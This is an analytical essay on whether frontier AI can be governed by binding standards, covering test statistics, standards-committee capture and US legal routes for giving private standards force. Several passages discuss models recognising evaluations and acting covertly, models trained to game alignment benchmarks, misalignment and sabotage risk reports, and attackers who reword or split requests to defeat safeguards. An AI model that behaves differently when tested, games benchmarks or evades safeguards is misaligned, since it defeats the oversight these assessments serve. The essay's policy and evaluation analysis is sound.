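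A hidden file is as good a measure as an accelerometer, because the model either retrieves it or does not. But this tests the model's own skill at breaking into a practice network, while the draft asks how much the model helps a person. To measure that help, testers would have to compare attackers who have the model with equally skilled attackers who have only a search engine and ordinary tools. They would also need a rule for questions that defenders ask as often as attackers do. A human or an AI model could read and grade each answer, which would satisfy Judge Miller more easily than it would satisfy the majority.

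No public authority has set a limit. Amodei proposes mandatory outside testing for cyberattacks and three other dangers, and would let the government block a model that presents "unacceptable risks", but does not say what level of risk is unacceptable. The draft's figure of 1 in 10,000 is only an example. If people sent a model a million requests for help with attacks each day, that rate would still allow nearly a hundred successes a day. We know how the HIC limit relates to skull fractures, but nobody can yet say how a given rate of bad answers would affect hospitals or banks.

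### How many trials a limit would take

Even if the draft's limit were kept, a tester would have to show that the model's failure rate was below it. A test run with no failures does not show that the rate is zero.

Let p be the true chance that the model fails in any one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that p is below some limit, the tester needs enough trials that a model failing at exactly that rate would pass them all at most 5 per cent of the time. Setting (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> equal to 0.05 and solving gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials if none fails, or about 47,000 if one does.

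If all 43 runs in AISI's test had been clean, they would have shown only that the failure rate was below about 7 per cent. Nine were bad, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from roughly 11 to 35 per cent. Running 30,000 trials is practical when a program can ask a question and score the answer in seconds, but it would take about 120 years of work if each trial took a person a working day.

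A good model can also easily fail a test that requires 30,000 trials without a failure. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 20,000, half the limit, has only about a 22 per cent chance of passing. The developer might pass its own test and then fail the regulator's, even if neither made a mistake. The court wanted to protect carmakers from this kind of uncertainty. Testers can reduce it by running many more trials and allowing a few failures.

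Vehicle regulators have resisted such allowances. SAE's standards for turn-signal flashers let a percentage fail because makers could not eliminate occasional random faults. A passage in *Wagner Electric Corporation v. Volpe*, a 1972 case about those flashers, calls the allowance inappropriate for a regulation because the Act prohibits the sale of any item that does not comply. An AI law with a statistical limit would instead have to define a compliant model by its rate of failure.

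### Attackers who adapt and models that recognise tests

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble the situations in which people will use the model. Safety tests for AI tend to violate both assumptions.

Trials first lose their independence when testers choose the questions. If testers write 100 requests and rephrase each one 300 times, they have 30,000 trials, but the answers to rephrasings of the same request will tend to pass or fail together. In the worst case, the test provides only about 100 independent pieces of evidence, which put the upper bound on the failure rate at 3 per cent instead of 0.01 per cent.

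Attackers are a bigger problem for the calculation because they do not choose their requests at random. A person who wants help with an attack can try one wording after another, break a forbidden task into innocent-looking pieces, and publish whatever works. If one prompt in a billion defeats the safeguards every time, 30,000 random trials will almost certainly miss it, but once someone posts it online, the failure rate among attackers may be close to 100 per cent. Testers can hire skilled people to attack the model and record how long they take. The result is valuable evidence, but it depends on who the attackers are, so it is hard to repeat exactly. Someone may also find a new method the day after the test.

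A model that recognises a test breaks the second assumption, because it may behave differently elsewhere. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed their cars to do this, but a model could learn it in training without anyone intending it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that the company's models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes, and may be more able to act covertly than it has found. Running more trials of the same kind does not help, because they all carry the same bias. Testers can make their tests more realistic or look for signs of recognition inside the model, but then the assurance depends on how well those methods work.

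### How well evaluators could measure the risk in 2026

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates frontier models, published assessments in 2026 that show how well these risks can be measured. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to establish quickly what the model could not do. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR could not set an upper limit on its abilities from the results. METR still judged that the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgement partly on past trends and information from Anthropic. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were also becoming harder to measure. A test that the best models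 can nearly complete gives little information about the limits of their abilities.

METR also reviewed Anthropic's own conclusions about risk. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers the misalignment section of the August report, which deals with models that pursue aims their developer did not intend. The reviewers' best guess in October was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low. They based this mainly on the models' still limited abilities, and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. The review was fairly lightweight and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could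 have vetoed its publication, though it redacted nothing. The reviewers' doubts are more credible because they were so critical under those terms.

This is a serious problem for premise 1. If the models are safe because their abilities are low, that assurance weakens as models become more capable, and the evaluators do not trust the methods that would have to replace it.

The reviews of automated research support the same conclusion. Anthropic's February report called the risk very low, partly because of a survey of how people used its model. METR (2026) found in May that the survey's sample was too small and its questions too coarse to support much, and that the company had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed with the report's conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data for the August report. METR's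 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was low, but called it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine the evidence, because much of it had several plausible interpretations. Even with unusual access, evaluators could not say for certain which side of the threshold a model was on, whereas anyone can see that a car with a HIC of 690 is below the limit.

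Premise 1 therefore holds for some dangers but not for others. A regulator could already write a checkable rule about whether a model refuses a fixed set of dangerous requests, or whether a company's security measures meet a specification. For loss of control, there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, as Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra adds that when a model does well on an alignment benchmark, it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught it to do well on benchmarks.

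### Binding a firm before good tests exist

Supporters of regulation can reply that the law could impose management requirements until a number is available. A safety case, like those proposed for self-driving cars, is a demanding requirement of this kind.

Anthropic's risk reports show how a safety argument can be made testable. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the company's models of summer 2025 posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of sabotage. It was published with one internal review and one from METR. The August 2026 report is longer and divides its argument into numbered claims. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe and pervasive hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other controls would probably limit the harm from any remaining misalignment. Reviewers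 can challenge each claim separately, as METR did. If the law required such a report, a regulator could also punish a false statement in it without measuring the overall risk.

The *Chrysler* ruling would not prevent Congress from passing an AI law without objective terms, since that requirement comes from the vehicle statute. The majority thought it unfair to make carmakers develop both a new safety device and the test for it, though Judge Miller would have allowed it. A law that tells AI developers to choose their own thresholds and assessments does much the same. But the court did not decide the companies' separate argument that the standard was unconstitutionally vague, and a developer facing a fine for an inadequate safety case would probably raise it.

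The main objection to management requirements is that they certify paperwork. A company can follow a poor plan exactly and still release a dangerous model. Anthropic's February report, despite its weak survey and miscounted answer, would have satisfied a requirement merely to publish a risk assessment. Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024, when the dangers were less definite, Anthropic feared that early legislation would create "pointless or low-value compliance requirements" and miss the real risks, so it supported disclosure laws first. Amodei now thinks the dangers are clear enough for compulsory testing. The METR reviews suggest that the dangers are clearer than the methods of testing for them.

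Legislators could make the paperwork matter more by putting the burden of proof on the developer, so that a model stays off the market until its safety case persuades an independent reviewer. Whether a model passes then depends on how much doubt the reviewer may accept. The October review implies that Anthropic's models would have failed if the developer had to rule out misalignment confidently, but would have passed on the same evidence if a best guess of low risk were enough.

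Cotra thinks companies' safety claims are still too vague for an auditor to confirm or refute, so outside investigators should first produce evidence about the risks and publish as much of it as they can. Rival companies could then copy methods that work, scientists with no stake in the industry could help set the standards, and the public could see which evaluators were good. A legal duty to disclose evidence would fit this plan, and might in time produce the AI equivalent of a properly specified dummy. But commercial secrecy is a large obstacle. In METR's November assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

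Some management requirements are much easier to check than a whole safety case. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse that the August report disclosed. Anthropic introduced filters in May 2025 to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but the filters did not run on a large body of contractors' conversations until April 2026. Critics of management requirements would expect this kind of gap between a company's stated safeguards and its practice. But the company's logs show whether a filter was running on a given day, so an inspector with access to them can check this without measuring how dangerous the model is.

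## Who drafts the standard, and how drafting can be captured

Premise 2 of the argument for binding AI standards is that experts can fairly draft requirements that an inspector can check, even though many of these experts work for the companies that will have to meet them. The main threat to this premise is capture, in which a rule, or the body that writes it, is skewed towards the interests of the firms it should restrain.

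### From proposal to publication

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, which include some used in schools, workplaces and critical infrastructure, to have a quality management system. The Act leaves the details to a standard. In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies whose members are national standards bodies, for standards on ten subjects, including this one. The quality management standard went to their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, and then to one of its working groups, where individual experts write the text.

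Experts often base a working draft on material they bring with them. *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reports that American technology companies pushed to base the European standard on ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard on managing AI. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard and was also the editor of the European one. Opponents pointed out that ISO/IEC 42001 deals with an organisation and its processes, while the AI Act deals with products. The dispute delayed the work by more than a year. The experts eventually agreed to go through the text line by line, keep what fitted the Act and rewrite the rest.

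Once a working group has a full draft, CEN and CENELEC open it to a public enquiry, which usually lasts twelve weeks. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) explains that anyone in a member country may comment, even if they don't belong to the national standards body. The working group then meets to decide which comments to accept.

The experts aim for consensus, which in standards work means that no important group still opposes a substantial point after the others have tried to resolve its objections. Unanimity is not required, and the chair usually judges whether the group has reached consensus. Each national body then settles its position in a committee of its own members before a formal vote, which usually runs for eight weeks. If the draft passes, CEN and CENELEC publish it and review it at least every five years. An ISO standard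 typically takes about three years from proposal to publication. The Commission wanted the AI Act standards in 2025, but they were still unfinished in February 2026.

Regulators rely on such committees because companies hold much of the technical knowledge. According to the opinions in the US Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982), the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) then had more than 400 codes and standards, largely the work of volunteers from industry and government. Its code for boilers and pressure vessels ran to some 18,000 pages and drew 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year. Few governments could hire enough engineers to replace those volunteers. But a person who knows boilers well enough to write the code may well work for a firm that sells boiler parts, and the code can determine whether anyone buys a competitor's parts.

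### A boiler code turned against a competitor

A boiler that runs short of water can explode. ASME's code therefore required every heating boiler to have a device that cuts off the fuel when the water falls to the lowest visible part of a glass gauge. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. Hydrolevel, a newcomer, sold one with a built-in time delay. In early 1971, Hydrolevel won an important McDonnell & Miller customer, the Brooklyn Union Gas Company.

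John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, met and helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay would comply. Another McDonnell & Miller executive sent it. ASME's staff routinely passed such questions to the subcommittee's chairman, so the letter came back to Hardin. He could answer without consulting the other members if he treated the answer as unofficial. The reply, on ASME's letterhead and signed by a staff member, warned that with a time delay there was "no positive assurance" that the water would stay above the danger point. The reasoning was poor, because a device with a delay is safe if the installer places it high enough. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen still told customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code.

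Hydrolevel complained in 1972. The full committee conceded that the code did not forbid time delays, but James, who by then chaired the subcommittee, suggested a warning about them that the committee put at the end of its letter. After a newspaper reported the dispute in 1974, ASME investigated and cleared all its officials. James's part in the original letter became public only through testimony to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. Hydrolevel sued, but before the trial it had to sell all its assets, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

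The Supreme Court ruled six to three that ASME was liable under antitrust law, even though the two officers had not acted for ASME's benefit. Five of the six reasoned that the officers had used the authority of ASME's name, and that only ASME could organise itself to prevent this from happening again. Justice Powell objected in dissent that one fraudulent answer among thousands could cripple a nonprofit society.

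James and Hardin did not need to change the code. Officers in their position would have more discretion under an AI standard, because a phrase such as "meaningful help with a cyberattack" needs far more interpretation than a water level.

### A packed meeting

The steel companies in the US Supreme Court case *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) worked in the open and broke none of the rules of the National Fire Protection Association, which publishes the National Electrical Code. Many American states and cities adopt the code as law with little or no change. In 1980 the code allowed builders to run wires through steel conduit (tubing). A maker of plastic conduit proposed adding its product, which it said was more flexible, cheaper to install and less likely to cause short circuits. There was a scientific reason for caution, since burning plastic in a high-rise building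 might give off toxic fumes. One of the association's expert panels approved the proposal, which then needed a simple majority vote at the annual meeting.

Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, planned the vote with others in the steel business. At one planning meeting it pledged to bring at least 100 people, according to the appeals court's opinion in *Indian Head Inc v. Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation*. Allied Tube brought 155, including the wife of its national sales director, and the steel group as a whole recruited 230. The companies spent more than $100,000 on their recruits' membership and attendance. Group leaders with walkie-talkies told the recruits where to sit and how to vote, and none of the recruits spoke. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The association's board rejected an appeal, finding that the steel group had circumvented the rules but had not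 violated them.

A jury found that Allied had subverted the procedure and unreasonably restrained trade, and awarded $3.8 million, which antitrust law triples. It also found that Allied had acted at least partly from a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe. The Supreme Court ruled by seven votes to two that Allied could not claim the immunity given to those who lobby a legislature, because no government had given the association official authority and some of its members stood to gain from keeping a competitor out. The association allowed plastic conduit in buildings of fewer than three storeys in its 1984 code and in all buildings in 1987.

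These rulings give standards bodies a strong reason to police their committees, but they protect competitors better than the public. The victim in each case was a company that knew what it had lost and could sue. A small AI developer might also sue if an overly strict standard raised its costs of competing with large developers, but there would probably be no such plaintiff if a standard was too weak and suited every developer.

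Antitrust law also offers less protection when a standard becomes law, because firms that persuade a government to restrict competition are generally immune from antitrust suits. In *Allied Tube*, the jury awarded damages only for profits lost through the code's own influence on the market, not for losses caused by governments adopting it.

### Who sits on the AI committees

JTC 21 does not publish a list of its members, so Corporate Europe Observatory compiled one. Its researchers searched LinkedIn for people who said they took part, then added some who were identified as participants in other members' posts or on conference pages. By January 2025 they had found 143 people, of whom 54 represented companies and 24 consultancies. They also examined the AI committees of three national standards bodies.

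| Committee | Industry | Academics and researchers | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 (143 people identified) | 55 per cent, including consultancies | 16 per cent, including think tanks | 9 per cent |
| France | More than half | 18 per cent | 4 per cent |
| United Kingdom (89 members) | More than half | About one in five | 2 people |
| Netherlands (52 members) | 30 people | Not given | Fewer organisations than Philips has branches on the committee |

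The JTC 21 figures are rough. The Commission put the true number of experts at more than 200, and consultants may be overrepresented because they have more reason than civil servants to advertise a committee seat on LinkedIn. The national figures are more reliable because they come from the bodies' own lists, and they matter more because the national bodies cast the votes. A multinational can join the national body of every country where it has a branch. One expert described hearing people from seven countries give very similar opinions, then realising they all had the same line manager. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, although a delegation's leader must present the national committee's agreed position.

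A newer count seems to contradict the Observatory's. In March 2025, a JTC 21 task group sent out a questionnaire on the experts' backgrounds. In February 2026, the European Commission cited the results in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission said that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The results are behind a login.

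Both counts could be right. If the 24 consultants in the Observatory's sample described themselves as independent, company representatives would make up only 38 per cent of it. Consultants do not have to declare publicly whose interests they represent, so outsiders cannot tell how many represent technology companies.

In their reply to the Ombudsman about transparency, CEN and CENELEC cited the public enquiry, a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers, and said that this went beyond their usual practice. JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, was more candid with the Observatory, saying that large corporations typically have more resources than nonprofit participants, however hard the nonprofits try. People in the industry complain too. *Making digital regulation work* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) identifies an imbalance of participation and influence in the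 committees, and Kilian is a board member of the German AI Association and runs an AI testing company.

Corporate influence may be stronger still at the international level. When the Observatory investigated, a Huawei vice president chaired the joint AI committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and company employees edited six of the seven standards whose editors the Observatory could identify. European standards bodies often adopt the committee's work. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 9* (2025) lists 11 AI documents that CEN and CENELEC had published, most of them adopted from ISO and IEC.

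JTC 21 is a guide to how a committee on frontier AI might work, but it drafts standards for high-risk systems. The Observatory names Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and Google among the participating companies, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

### How well the safeguards work

Balance rules limit the share of seats that one interest may hold. ANSI, which accredits American standards bodies, has traditionally set the limit at a third for safety standards. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (2011) argues that taking part in a standards committee is ethical when the committee has an equal balance of interests and its members fully disclose theirs. But limiting seats on the expert panel would not have stopped the steel makers, who lost there and won at the general meeting. A balance rule has to cover every vote, and it depends on knowing who pays each member.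 JTC 21's internal platform shows only which national body appointed an expert. The Commission has rejected using the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups there, saying they would keep out every company that provides AI systems. That is a fair objection to excluding people with conflicts, but a duty to name employers and clients would not exclude anyone.

EU law also reserves a place for four organisations that represent small firms, consumers, environmental interests and workers. They can join the discussions but not vote. Together they receive about €4.2 million a year in EU grants for standards on all subjects, of which the trade unions' share is €366,000. Even so, the small firms' organisation chairs the working group responsible for quality and risk management, and the consumers' organisation has experts in every working group. The reserved places give all four organisations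 some influence over the text, but ISO and IEC committees do not admit them automatically. Independent academics have no guaranteed place, and experts typically pay their own travel costs.

Publishing comments and minutes would let outsiders see who asked for each change. The American helmet regulator did some of this when it published its drafts for comment and recorded the responses. CEN and CENELEC share their working documents only with participating organisations, and their code of conduct forbids members to reveal who said what without consent. The Commission argues that disclosure would harm the two bodies' commercial interests, since they sell standards. Confidentiality may also help engineers to speak against their employers' position, but it would equally protect anyone who abused the process as Hardin did.

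The EU's highest court ruled in 2024 that the public must have access to finished harmonised standards, but it did not decide whether the public must also have access to minutes and lists of participants, as the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) notes. The Ombudsman's inquiry ended on 25 November 2026. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open.

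Governments can also send their own officials to the committees that draft standards. Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21 as observers. They can explain the law and spot problems early, but they don't vote or take part in the drafting. A member of one national AI committee told the Observatory that about twenty people on that committee keep track of the work and at most five write.

The Commission's power to refuse a finished standard has the best record so far. ISO/IEC 42001 treats risk as risk to the organisation, while the AI Act covers risk to people's health, safety and rights. An expert who sat on both committees said nobody had challenged the ISO definition until it came up in JTC 21. The Commission then ruled the standard unsuitable for the Act's quality management requirement. In February 2025, about a dozen officials also reviewed all the draft AI standards and found problems,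 including with the level of detail in the technical requirements.

A veto, though, would not prevent a slanted interpretation issued after approval, and each refusal delays a standard that is already late. An authority with no text of its own may accept a weak standard because the alternative is having none. The AI Act lets the Commission write its own specifications, but in February 2026 it had no plans to do so. Premise 2 is therefore too optimistic about committees left to themselves. The premise is more plausible where a public authority employs enough experts to judge a draft and is prepared to replace it.

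### When the experts work for the firms

These safeguards all depend on having enough knowledgeable people outside the regulated firms. It is doubtful that there are enough for frontier models, because only a few companies train them and much of the evidence about their behaviour is private. METR could review Anthropic's risk reports in depth only because Anthropic shared its data. A committee that limited developers to a third of the seats might lack people who know how a model could cheat a test, but without a limit, developers might end up writing the tests their own models must pass. The standards body that leading American laboratories are planning faces the same choice.

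It would help to have developers' staff explain their systems and criticise drafts, while people with no stake in the outcome wrote the text and voted on it. The EU tried something similar when it appointed outside chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to lead the drafting of its code of practice on general-purpose models. Corporate Europe Observatory objected that model developers had workshops with the chairs without other groups present. Outside drafters would also depend on what the companies chose to tell them, unless the law gave them access to the evidence.

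Even independent drafters might disagree. In its October 2026 review, METR thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but found the company's report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment. Two honest experts could read that evidence and disagree about whether the model should pass. *Standardised bias?*, an article on the AI Act, describes a similar problem with tests for discrimination. Critics say that standards bodies lack the legitimacy to settle such questions, and that consensus may be impossible while the science is unsettled. When committees can't agree on what results to require, they often prescribe a process instead, which Hallensleben concedes makes it harder to enforce an outcome.

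Self-interest is also hard to distinguish from honest doubt. The steel makers wanted to keep out a competitor, but they also partly believed its product was dangerous. An AI developer's employee who calls a test unreliable may be right, and the objection may also save the company a year's delay.

Much depends on what the law allows while a committee is deadlocked. If developers may release models until a standard exists, they benefit from delay, and some of the Observatory's sources suspected that large technology companies were deliberately slowing JTC 21's work. If models must meet a standard before release, developers have a strong reason to agree, but a committed opponent of AI could block a release by refusing to agree. A legislature that chose the second rule would have to let somebody outside the committee break a deadlock.

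## Legal routes from an expert draft to a binding rule

A standards committee cannot fine anyone, and its text becomes law only when a legislature or an agency gives it legal force. Premise 3 is that this can be done lawfully. American law offers several ways to do it, which differ in who writes the text, who approves it, who enforces it and who can change it afterwards. Who can change the text matters most for frontier AI, because a test can lose its value within months.

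### Naming one edition of a private standard

The usual route is incorporation by reference, in which an agency's rule cites a private standard, making it bind firms as if the agency had printed it in full. The federal car safety agency did this in a 1967 rule that cited SAE's steering-wheel test. The standards body writes the text. The agency approves it, usually after publishing a proposal and considering comments, and then enforces it.

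Congress has made private standards the default for federal agencies. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 directs agencies to use the technical standards of "voluntary consensus standards bodies" unless that would be unlawful or impractical (quoted in Marchant, 2025, *Swords and Shields*). In *Circular A-119*, last revised in 2016, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) says agencies should draw on private expertise, take part in standards committees, and avoid writing their own standard where an existing one would do. According to OMB, the Act largely wrote existing policy into law. The Act does not require an agency to regulate, and an agency that finds the private standard too weak can write its own and explain why.

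A regulation normally adopts only one dated edition of a standard. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) limits an incorporation to the edition that the Director of the Federal Register has approved and excludes future revisions. The current eCFR section *What is the proper language of incorporation?* requires the reference to be precise and complete. If a regulation could adopt "the latest edition", a private committee could change the law without public notice or an official's decision, and a firm might then face penalties under a text that the agency had never read.

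But the agency must go through another rulemaking to adopt each new edition, and it often has more urgent work. The workplace rule on flammable liquids is still based largely on the 1969 edition of a fire code that the National Fire Protection Association has revised many times since. Inspectors work around this by not fining employers who follow a newer standard that protects workers at least as well, but they cannot punish employers who keep to the old text.

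Standards bodies also sell their documents, so people may have to pay to read a rule that binds them. *Incorporation By Reference*, a Federal Register notice, describes a petition to make standards with the force of law free online. In 2014 the Office of the Federal Register declined to require this and instead told agencies to explain how they had made the documents reasonably available. In 2023 a federal appeals court allowed a non-profit to post incorporated standards on its website.

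Incorporation by reference would work for the parts of an AI rule that change slowly, such as how a developer must secure its computers or keep its records, but it is a poor way to adopt a test of dangerous abilities. A regulation that named the 2027 edition of such a test would still name it in 2029, even if every new model by then recognised the questions.

### The workplace standards of 1971

Congress tried a faster version of this route in the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. The Act gave the new Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) two years to turn existing consensus standards into law without asking for public comment. Workers needed protection at once, and bodies such as ANSI and the National Fire Protection Association had already published standards on ladders, machine guards and fire exits. The Act took effect on 28 April 1971, and OSHA published its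 first package of standards on 29 May, in about 250 pages of the Federal Register.

The committees had written much of this text as advice, using "should" for good practice that a sensible employer might depart from. OSHA changed "should" to "shall" in some of these passages, and in 1977 a federal appeals court refused to enforce one of them, on scaffolds, in *Usery v. Kennecott Copper*. The court reasoned that the shortcut allowed OSHA to adopt a consensus standard but not to alter it in the process.

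Other provisions were trivial or out of date. One banned ice in drinking water, a precaution dating from when people cut ice from polluted ponds and rivers. Others fixed the shape of toilet seats and the dimensions of wooden ladders in great detail. Companies could ignore a silly clause while the standards were voluntary, but once they were binding, inspectors could fine employers for breaking it. Because OSHA had adopted everything at once, nobody there had asked whether each clause was worth enforcing, and the agency had no recorded reasons to show angry employers. OSHA became a national joke, and in 1978, after taking public comments, it revoked 928 provisions.

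Clauses that were too weak proved harder to remove. The 1971 package also contained about 400 limits on workers' exposure to chemicals, most of them from a 1968 list by a private association of industrial hygienists. In 1989 OSHA tried to tighten or add limits for 376 substances in a single rule. A federal appeals court threw out the whole rule in 1992 because OSHA had not shown for each substance that the old limit left a significant risk and that industry could meet the new one. Most of the 1971 limits still apply.

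OSHA needed a great deal of evidence to change the limits, though it had needed almost none to adopt them. An AI agency in a hurry could make the same mistake by adopting the developers' published safety frameworks, or an international standard, wholesale. The text would have legal force within weeks, but its weakest parts might still be binding after every model its drafters had seen was out of use.

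### The toy standard and its 180-day clock

In 2007 companies recalled millions of toys, many of them for lead paint or for small magnets that children could swallow. Congress responded with the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008, which made ASTM's toy standard, F963, binding from February 2009. The Act also provided for updates:

1. ASTM revises the standard through its committee and notifies the Consumer Product Safety Commission.
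2. The Commission has 90 days to tell ASTM that the revision, or part of it, does not improve safety.
3. If the Commission objects, the existing text stays in force.
4. If it does not, the revision becomes a binding federal standard 180 days after ASTM's notice.

A new edition of the toy standard therefore becomes law unless the Commission rejects it, whereas an edition incorporated by reference remains law until the agency changes its rule. The 2023 toy edition became binding on 20 April 2024, about six months after ASTM published it. The Commission's rule for bicycle helmets does not update automatically and still uses the impact limit adopted in 1998.

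The Commission has used its veto. When ASTM's 2008 revision dropped the requirements for toy chests, whose lids can fall on a child's neck, the Commission objected to that change, accepted the rest, and kept the old section in force. It may also write stricter toy rules of its own. It enforces both ASTM's rules and its own, aided by a requirement that accredited laboratories test toys before sale.

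Since the Commission can refuse any change that doesn't improve safety, the law works roughly like a ratchet. But the Commission has to judge which version is safer, which is fairly obvious for a toy chest and can be less so for an AI model. A revised AI standard might replace 500 old questions about pathogens with 50 long experiments, and reasonable experts could disagree about which test was stricter. An agency without the staff to run both within 90 days would have to guess, and if it did nothing, the change would become law.

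The legal deadline for adoption also does not speed up the committee's revisions. ASTM published editions in 2011, 2016, 2017 and 2023, so manufacturers waited up to six years for a new text and then six months for it to become binding.

### Private bodies that also enforce: the grid and the brokers

Electricity companies founded the body now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) in 1968, after a blackout across the north-eastern states. Its reliability rules were voluntary. On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into trees that the local utility, FirstEnergy, had failed to trim, and the alarm software in the company's control room had stopped working without the operators noticing. The failure spread until about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The two governments' investigation found several violations of NERC's rules, and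 its first recommendation was to make the rules compulsory, with penalties.

In the Energy Policy Act of 2005, Congress created a way to make reliability standards for the electric grid binding. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) drafts a standard, its members vote on it, and NERC submits it to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). FERC may approve the standard if it is in the public interest, or send it back. It may also order NERC to produce a standard on a particular subject, but it may not write the standard itself and must give due weight to NERC's technical judgement. In 2007 FERC approved 83 of the first 107 standards and ordered improvements to 56 of those 83, so companies had binding rules to follow while NERC improved them.

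NERC and its regional partners investigate violations and propose penalties, which can exceed a million dollars a day. FERC can review a penalty before it takes effect, which is no sooner than 31 days after NERC files it with FERC. FERC can also investigate and punish a company on its own initiative.

Without an order from FERC, this system can be slow. Frozen equipment cut power in Texas in February 2011, and federal investigators recommended that generators prepare for winter. The industry issued voluntary guidance. In February 2021, frozen equipment contributed to much larger outages, and more than 200 people died. The first binding standard on preparing generators for cold weather took effect in April 2023. NERC has moved much faster when FERC has ordered a standard. After gunmen damaged 17 transformers at a California substation in 2013, FERC gave NERC 90 days to write a standard on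 physical security. NERC met the deadline, and FERC approved the standard within the year. NERC's rules also allow its board to bypass the members if they vote down a standard that FERC has ordered, which is one way to break a deadlock in a standards committee.

Christopher Covino, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), recommends the electric grid as a model for regulating AI. AI developers already had voluntary safety commitments and an industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, which Congress could turn into a body that writes and enforces standards. Covino thinks this plan could win votes that a new regulator could not, but accepts that critics would worry about capture and lax standards. The remedy would be a technically competent public agency overseeing the industry body. Covino also concedes that the grid's self-regulation took decades to develop. Utilities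 had been drafting common rules for more than 35 years when Congress made them binding, and the 2003 blackout had shown which rules mattered.

Stockbrokers are regulated in a similar way. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that writes and enforces rules for its own industry. Federal law requires most brokers to join it, and it can fine or expel its members. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve most of FINRA's rules. The SEC can also add to, delete or rewrite those rules itself, whereas FERC has to order NERC to make changes.

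### How much power a private body may hold

The Constitution gives Congress the power to make laws and the President the power to carry them out. Congress can let private parties help with either job, but courts limit how much they can do.

The classic case is *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936). Under a 1935 law, if the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal agreed on maximum working hours with representatives of more than half the miners, those hours bound every other mine. The Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because the majority could use the law against competitors with different interests. Congress then passed a new law under which boards of producers proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld that law in 1940. Industry supplied the proposals under both laws, but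 under the second a public body made the decision.

The Court applied the same test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* in June 2025. Telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidises service in poor and remote areas. A private company calculates how much the fund will need, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the figures to set the payments. By six votes to three, the Court found this lawful because the company only advised. The FCC appointed the company's board, approved its budget, and could revise its figures before they took effect.

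Horse racing is a harder case. In 2020 Congress empowered a private corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to approve any rule that was consistent with the law. When people objected to a rule about horseshoes, the FTC said it had no power to question the Authority's choice. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck the scheme down in 2022. Congress then gave the FTC the power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" the rules, an idea borrowed from the law on FINRA. FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026), a law firm's summary of the litigation, notes that all three appeals courts to consider the amended rule-making system have upheld it.

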